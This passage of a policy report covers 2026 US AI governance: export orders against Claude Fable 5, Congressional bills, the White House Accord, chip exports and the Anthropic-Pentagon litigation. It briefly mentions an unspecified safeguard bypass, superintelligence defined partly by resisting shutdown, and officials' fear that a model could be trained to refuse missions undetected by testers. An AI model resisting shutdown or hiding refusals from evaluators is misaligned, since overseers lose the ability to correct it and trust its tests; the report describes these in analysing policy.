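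An earlier draft of the order, obtained by Politico, had asked for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the signed order, which asks for only about a month, as friendlier to business. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, writes that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he had concerns about a similar policy. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who attributed the delay to objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The change between drafts and the named objector are better evidence of influence than the final text alone, but a consultant's account can't show what persuaded the president.

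Security officials kept the parts of the order that matter most to them. Its tests cover only one dangerous capability, hacking. Early access to a model that finds software flaws could help the NSA defend government systems and break into foreign ones. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate" and will have little chance to challenge a designation based on a classified record.

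The framework for the reviews was also confidential. In September, 28 organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that some details might have to stay secret but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and enable regulatory capture. The signatories had not seen the framework, so they could not identify any clause that favoured anyone.

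### The order against Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used an older power to restrict access to a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and given a limited group of customers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

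A government order caused the suspension. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 Following US Export Control Directive* reports that a US official confirmed the order, and calls it the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

The government's reasons are much less certain. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also said that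 government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates Fable 5's return to 1 July. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Mythos 5 returned only for selected, government-approved American organisations, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

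The June order's promise not to create a compulsory licence limits only the order itself, and in this episode the Commerce Department acted under separate export powers. Early access, which the order had made voluntary, became part of what Anthropic offered to get its models back on sale. Other developers deciding whether to volunteer now know that refusing might harm them, even if no official threatens them.

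### Congress writes its own rules

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft adopted much of the states' approach, including the $500 million revenue threshold and a requirement that each large developer publish a safety framework, but it went further on audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would have checked each company every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. A violation could have cost $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' consent, would have received $300 million over three years.

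In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how developers build models, but would have kept their power over how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

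Supporters and critics reacted more to the draft's preemption of state law than to its safety duties. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the supporters, and the AFL-CIO trade union federation and several consumer groups among the critics. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze to get other state measures struck down in court.

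The draft was then divided into smaller bills, partly because, as *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains, a single bill might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

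The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government a power that none of the three states has. If the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", he or she could issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing, releasing or even internally using a model. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would also receive a copy of each order. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day.

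Anthropic says it received no comparable hearing or statement of reasons in June. The Act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have helped Anthropic, because officials could still give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreigners.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption. Suppose the final Act required companies to report incidents within ten days. Under a federal ceiling, that deadline would apply everywhere. Under a floor, New York could keep its stricter limit of 72 hours, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15 days. If a state law were stricter in one respect and looser in another, someone, probably a court, would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses.

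The election may help explain the change. In July Trahan needed support from a Republican majority. By 19 November the Democrats had won both chambers, and many of her Democratic colleagues had opposed preemption from the start. The new outline keeps the safety duties and adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, but it drops the main benefit for industry, relief from stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

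### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

While Congress was still discussing its bills, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
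2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The Accord is not legally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no common testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what an auditor found, or to delay a model that fails. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves.

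The promises could still become legally enforceable if a company writes them into its safety framework in California, where the state can enforce them. Enforcement of the president's voluntary agreement would then depend on the kind of state law he has tried to remove.

The Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could give the companies immunity from antitrust law, but an agreement with the president does not. A developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down therefore has a practical reason to ask for legislation.

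On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a legal definition within 60 days. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had introduced a bill that month to ban "artificial superintelligence", so the government's new name for the whole technology was also the name of something Congress might prohibit. Sanders defined artificial superintelligence partly by its ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down.

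On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of four officials. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. They must consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

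Two of the four seats belong to intelligence and defence, which fits Trump's stated purpose of ensuring that the country "continues to lead the World". Ferguson's agency can protect consumers, but it also proposed the statement against state laws. Kupor's presence suggests an interest in hiring technical staff and using AI inside the government. Nobody on the Force represents the labour or health departments, or the Commerce Department, which tests models and enforces the controls on chips.

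The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which gives the White House the first say over its findings and a chance to settle disagreements among the members in private. A regulator created by Congress would have a budget, duties and a public record that outlast one president. The list of members supports only limited conclusions, though, because the Force has to write a report but has no rules to enforce, and its members could have influenced policy through their own agencies without it.

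### Nvidia's chips: revenue against security

Commercial and security goals conflicted most openly over the H200, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. The H200 is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips and is powerful enough to train advanced AI. Supporters of the sales argued that strict licences could protect security without giving up the market to Chinese competitors. Opponents in both parties replied that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies.

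In 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. Its Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In the month the act was dropped, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

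Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) lists the terms for chip sales to China as third-party review, limits tied to sales in the United States, and a 25 per cent fee for the government. Stigler's question about the oil quotas applies to that fee. The fee raises revenue but does not improve security, because paying it does not make a chip any less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. It also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

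Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a bill that would have Congress review chip exports as it reviews large arms sales. Sacks endorsed a post claiming the bill was meant to limit Trump's authority, and Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's talking points. The dispute was also about who should decide on exports, because the bill would have moved part of that decision from the president to Congress.

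In November Mast released licensing records that showed the scale of the policy. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000), which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China. The licences are therefore good evidence of what the department was willing to allow, but not of how much military benefit China would have gained.

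A scandal then changed the politics. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. The Chinese government calls the allegation unfounded. Megaspeed already faced accusations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump personally lobbied the directors. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that barred Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

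Congress moved towards adopting three stricter measures, which sponsors from both parties wanted in the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had contributed provisions and technical comments without endorsing the measures. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed by 4 December. Congress still had to publish and pass the final bill.

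| Measure | What it would do | Who bears much of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad | Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad | Chip makers and overseas data centres |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then apply American controls to foreign firms | Toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron |

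Trump would give up less under the first measure than it seems, because he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The measure would turn his stated policy into a law that he could not trade away in negotiations with Beijing. Nvidia also has less to lose than it did in 2025. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML, a Dutch company with little electoral influence over senators, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China. It did obtain one concession. An earlier text banned it outright from servicing restricted machines there, but a later version would allow this with American permission.

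Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. It announced in the week of the agreement that it would require some foreign customers to install software that tracks the location of its chips. The company could therefore do more under pressure than its earlier doubts suggested.

### What the Democratic majorities can do from January 2027

In the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they will need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans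 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Republicans have joined Democrats in such numbers before, though seldom against their own president. Nearly all of them voted to remove the moratorium in 2025. In the last weeks of Trump's first term, Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill. Chip controls might attract a similar majority because they draw on both fear of China and distrust of Nvidia. Repealing the December order through the GUARDRAILS Act would be harder, because Republicans would have to vote directly against Trump.

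Democrats also disagree among themselves. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new committee on AI. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from federal testing standards and compulsory "kill switches" to Sanders's ban. A law on incident reports and audits has the best chance of winning both parties' votes. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates already support both ideas, which is the kind of coalition Yandle described. Trump might still veto such a law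 if it protected stricter state rules.

Congress has several powers that do not depend on Trump's signature. A majority can refuse to pass any preemption bill he wants. The Senate can reject his nominees to the agencies that deal with AI. Committees can call witnesses and subpoena documents, and Senate Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and Trump's part in Huang's return. Those documents could show who asked for the H200 licences and what officials knew about the buyers.

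If Trump and Congress deadlocked, the state laws would stand unless a court struck them down, and Trump would keep control of export orders, secret model tests and the Super Intelligence Force. Developers would face stricter state laws with no federal standard to replace them. States could also pass more of these laws, because the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

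## Court and contract records: how far the military can set the terms

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, influences what AI developers build and sell, even though it doesn't write general rules for them. It is a large customer, decides who may work with its secrets and can exclude suppliers on security grounds. In 2026 a dispute between the department and Anthropic led to two lawsuits. The court records include emails, contract terms and an internal memo that would normally have stayed private. They cover only one dispute, but they are better evidence of what officials wanted than public statements are.

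### Control through purchases and security powers

The simplest way for the military to set terms is to attach conditions to its purchases. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Congress did not vote on this condition, but a developer that wants to sell AI to the department must accept it or persuade officials to waive it.

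Much defence work also requires security approval. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the Top Secret clearance that let the company support classified projects. Officials can use such vetting to demand better protection against spies without needing a statute on the security of AI companies. Classification also restricts what a company may tell the public about its government work. It covers less than the nuclear secrecy of 1946 did, because the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of a developer's own research.

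The Defense Production Act gives the president a stronger power, which is to require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. Trump used it in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Orders under the Act do not nationalise a company, since it keeps its owners and managers. It is less clear whether a president could use the Act to make a developer sell a model on terms it has rejected, or retrain a model that refuses certain tasks. Retraining would mean making a new product, which is a bigger demand than selling more of an existing one.

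### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which no person decides whether to use force.

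In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later joined Trump's Super Intelligence Force.

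Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

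Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes.

### The case for each side

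The department could appeal to democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to consult several private policies during a conflict. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

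Officials also worried about what they could not see inside the model. WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute* reports that Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, told appeals judges in May that a failure during active operations could put service members' lives at risk. She also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that objected to a mission could train its next model to refuse, and testers might miss it.

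Amodei relied on Anthropic's knowledge of its own product when he told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. He accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him describing the exceptions as "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier, so Anthropic did not have much of a veto.

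Much of the disagreement is about the word "lawful". The department itself writes some of the rules that apply to it, including its policy on autonomous weapons. If it loosened that policy, an "any lawful use" clause would automatically allow whatever the new policy allowed, while Anthropic's ban would stay in force. But Anthropic can also change its policies, and the public has no vote on them.

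### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Anthropic challenged the first designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Hegseth had based it on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed to protect military computer systems. That statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin concluded that the definition covers covert acts and hacking, not an open disagreement over contract terms.

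The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Once the company has delivered a model to a national security system, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier.

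Lin found that the real reason for the designation was to retaliate against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after the designation became formal, he emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here." The email is strong evidence that he did not expect sabotage, though he might have had a narrower worry and been ready to trust Claude once Anthropic gave up its restrictions.

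She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all commerce with the company. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk notes that the department could still lawfully choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

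Hegseth's second designation relied on a 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Companies challenge exclusions under this law directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

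The court then upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He cited the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but did not think they mattered.

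This conclusion depends on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. Every developer arranges how its model behaves, and the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. On this reading, almost any of them could be a supply-chain risk. A defender of the ruling could answer that someone has to judge which refusals would endanger operations, and that Congress gave this job to the secretary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

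The table compares the two designations.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Similar acts, plus "otherwise manipulate" |
| Whether the supplier's motive matters | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
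| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Both rulings can stand because each court decided whether Hegseth had complied with a different law. The government made this point before the second ruling, calling the designations "distinct agency actions" in a filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit majority likewise wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

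The two rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Both courts considered what the same officials did in the same week, but Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's retaliation claim. A higher court could accept both readings of the statutes and still have to decide which court was right about retaliation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the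 case, because since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases. The prediction rests on a small sample. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

### What the department gained

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, suspended Claude in February but on 27 October agreed a 40 per cent discount on usage for government bodies. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* adds that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, by Anthropic's count.

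Anthropic and the department did not appear close to a settlement in November. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go beyond the two limits in the court record, so he was either describing other terms or exaggerating.

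Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion in November. Leung observed that defence contracts brought innovative American companies little revenue in 2016, and this still seems true of at least one frontier developer. The department's dependence on Claude also weakened its position. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

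But a threat can influence companies that the law does not cover. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defence. Under the first designation, they could also use it as a general tool for writing software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's announcement contained no such exceptions, and several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin pointed out that the Department of War could quietly enforce Hegseth's ban by giving no further contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor that depends on defence orders might drop Claude to be safe, which would give Hegseth effective control that he did not formally have.

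### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI received defence agreements with the same maximum value as Anthropic's in 2025. Hegseth's instruction has applied to new AI contracts with all suppliers since January 2026. On 24 February he implied that the other three companies had not objected to unrestricted lawful use, but he was negotiating at the time and had reason to make Anthropic feel isolated.

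OpenAI announced a deal with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that soon leaked. He was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss, so his judgement needs independent support.

Anthropic's limits were promises by the department, and the company had no technical means to enforce them or check compliance. A technical safeguard, by contrast, can block a request without a lawsuit. Its value depends on which requests it blocks and whether the department can have it removed.

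Opinion varied within the rival companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also filed in support. Their members sell to the government and would not want it to be able to blacklist a supplier over contract terms.

Competition between developers gives the department much of its power over their terms. If every frontier developer had kept the same two limits, officials would have had to accept them or do without a leading model. But each developer could gain a contract by giving way, which is the problem Olson described for small groups that need to act together. An explicit agreement among the companies to keep the limits might also have broken antitrust law.

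### Exemptions from civilian law and the military's own rules

Outside its contracts, a military may face few rules on AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company supplies or operates them. A targeting system that only an army uses is therefore exempt, but the developer of a general-purpose model that banks and hospitals also use must still test it for systemic risk. If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

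The exemption is weak evidence that armed forces lobbied for it. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so legislators would have had trouble regulating it whatever they wanted. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights and democracy also leaves out national defence. The American state laws exclude lawful federal activity, which would cover lawful military operations.

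Armed forces also write rules for themselves. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and testers must check that it works under realistic conditions.

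The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve development. The department must notify Congress of changes to the directive but does not need its approval. Like a company's safety framework, the directive is a form of self-regulation, because the organisation that follows the rules can also rewrite them. The tone can also change quickly. In his January memo on AI, Hegseth headed the section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

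Outsiders know much less about how China's military deals with AI companies. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a 2010 mobilisation law lets the authorities requisition civilian property for defence. China's rules on generative AI would not cover a model that only the army uses.

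Under these laws, a Chinese developer would probably find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse a military use. No comparable lawsuit has become public in China, which could mean that companies agree with the army, are afraid to object, or bargain in private. China has also made promises about military AI. In 2021 it called for human control over weapons in a position paper submitted to a UN weapons conference, and in November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether either country's forces comply.

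### Would a military regulator neglect public safety?

Critics of military control expect a defence ministry to put secrecy, access and speed before public safety. The Anthropic records most clearly support the expectation about access. Officials asked for unrestricted lawful use, threatened to compel it and punished a supplier that refused. The NSA's central role under the June order on model testing also supports that expectation.

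The government was also unnecessarily secretive. Anthropic saw the documents behind the first designation only after it sued, yet the government later filed the entire record in public. Lin found no evidence that the government had withheld notice to protect sensitive information.

The evidence on how quickly the military acts is mixed. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and officials produced almost all of the record behind the first designation within two days, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq. But this shows haste in only one dispute, and the same department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic. It also has each new Claude model tested before operational use, and Anthropic has no role in running the evaluation. New York's frontier AI law, by comparison, lets a developer release a model without any outside test.

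A military also has strong reasons to want reliable and secure AI. Soldiers may be the first to die if a model misidentifies a target, and an enemy that stole or corrupted the model could turn it against them. Swingle's argument about failure during operations was about reliability, and Amodei gave the same reason for refusing autonomous weapons. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so not everyone with long military experience saw the company's restrictions as a threat.

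Public safety requires more than a system that commanders can rely on. A surveillance system can be accurate, secure and obedient and still harm the people it watches. A model that never refuses a lawful order is more useful to an army, but it removes a possible check on an officer or government that abuses its power. Military testers have little reason to look for such harms, and they might classify the results if they found any.

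A military regulator would therefore probably be stricter than a civilian one on some risks and looser on others. It would have reason to investigate any theft of model weights by a foreign intelligence agency, a risk that California's reporting rules largely don't cover. It would be less likely to publish its findings, to protect a developer's right to refuse, or to limit the government's own use of AI. Rules for those purposes would have to come from a body independent of the military, such as a legislature or a court. In the United States, a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, which would let Congress set some of the terms that the Pentagon now sets by contract.

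## Interviews and document studies: how companies shape the rules

Anthropic's lawsuits put the Pentagon's emails and memos on the public record. Companies' dealings with lawmakers rarely become public in this way, because most happen in private meetings, over dinner, or in unpublished draft amendments. Researchers have tried to study these dealings by interviewing people who watch the companies at work, counting lobbyists, coding news articles, and reading what companies file with regulators.

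### When influence becomes capture

Regulators would probably write worse rules for AGI if they refused to listen to the companies that build it. A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what a proposed safeguard would cost.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "capture" for policies that both harm the public interest and result from industry's influence. This definition excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and good laws that they successfully lobbied for.

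Both conditions are hard to establish. Wei and colleagues asked experts which goals of AI regulation would serve the public and got 14 different answers, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. In New York, for example, the legislature banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and the governor then had the ban removed. People who agree on who lobbied whom can still disagree about whether the removal was a correction or capture, depending on whether they put innovation or preventing harm first.

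A company's help also tends to come mixed with its interests. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues an example from another industry. A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who had fought cybercrime, and at a hearing they offered useful expertise along with points that suited the exchange.

The design of a rule can reduce or increase this dependence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares specific rules with safety cases, in which a developer submits a written argument that its system is safe enough and the regulator reviews it. Safety cases give the work of showing that a system is safe to its developer, who has the most information about it. But reviewing them takes subjective judgement, which makes it easier for officials to favour a company, and officials who never have to specify safe practices themselves may develop less expertise.

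### What policy experts reported

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 expert interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

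| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions lawmakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
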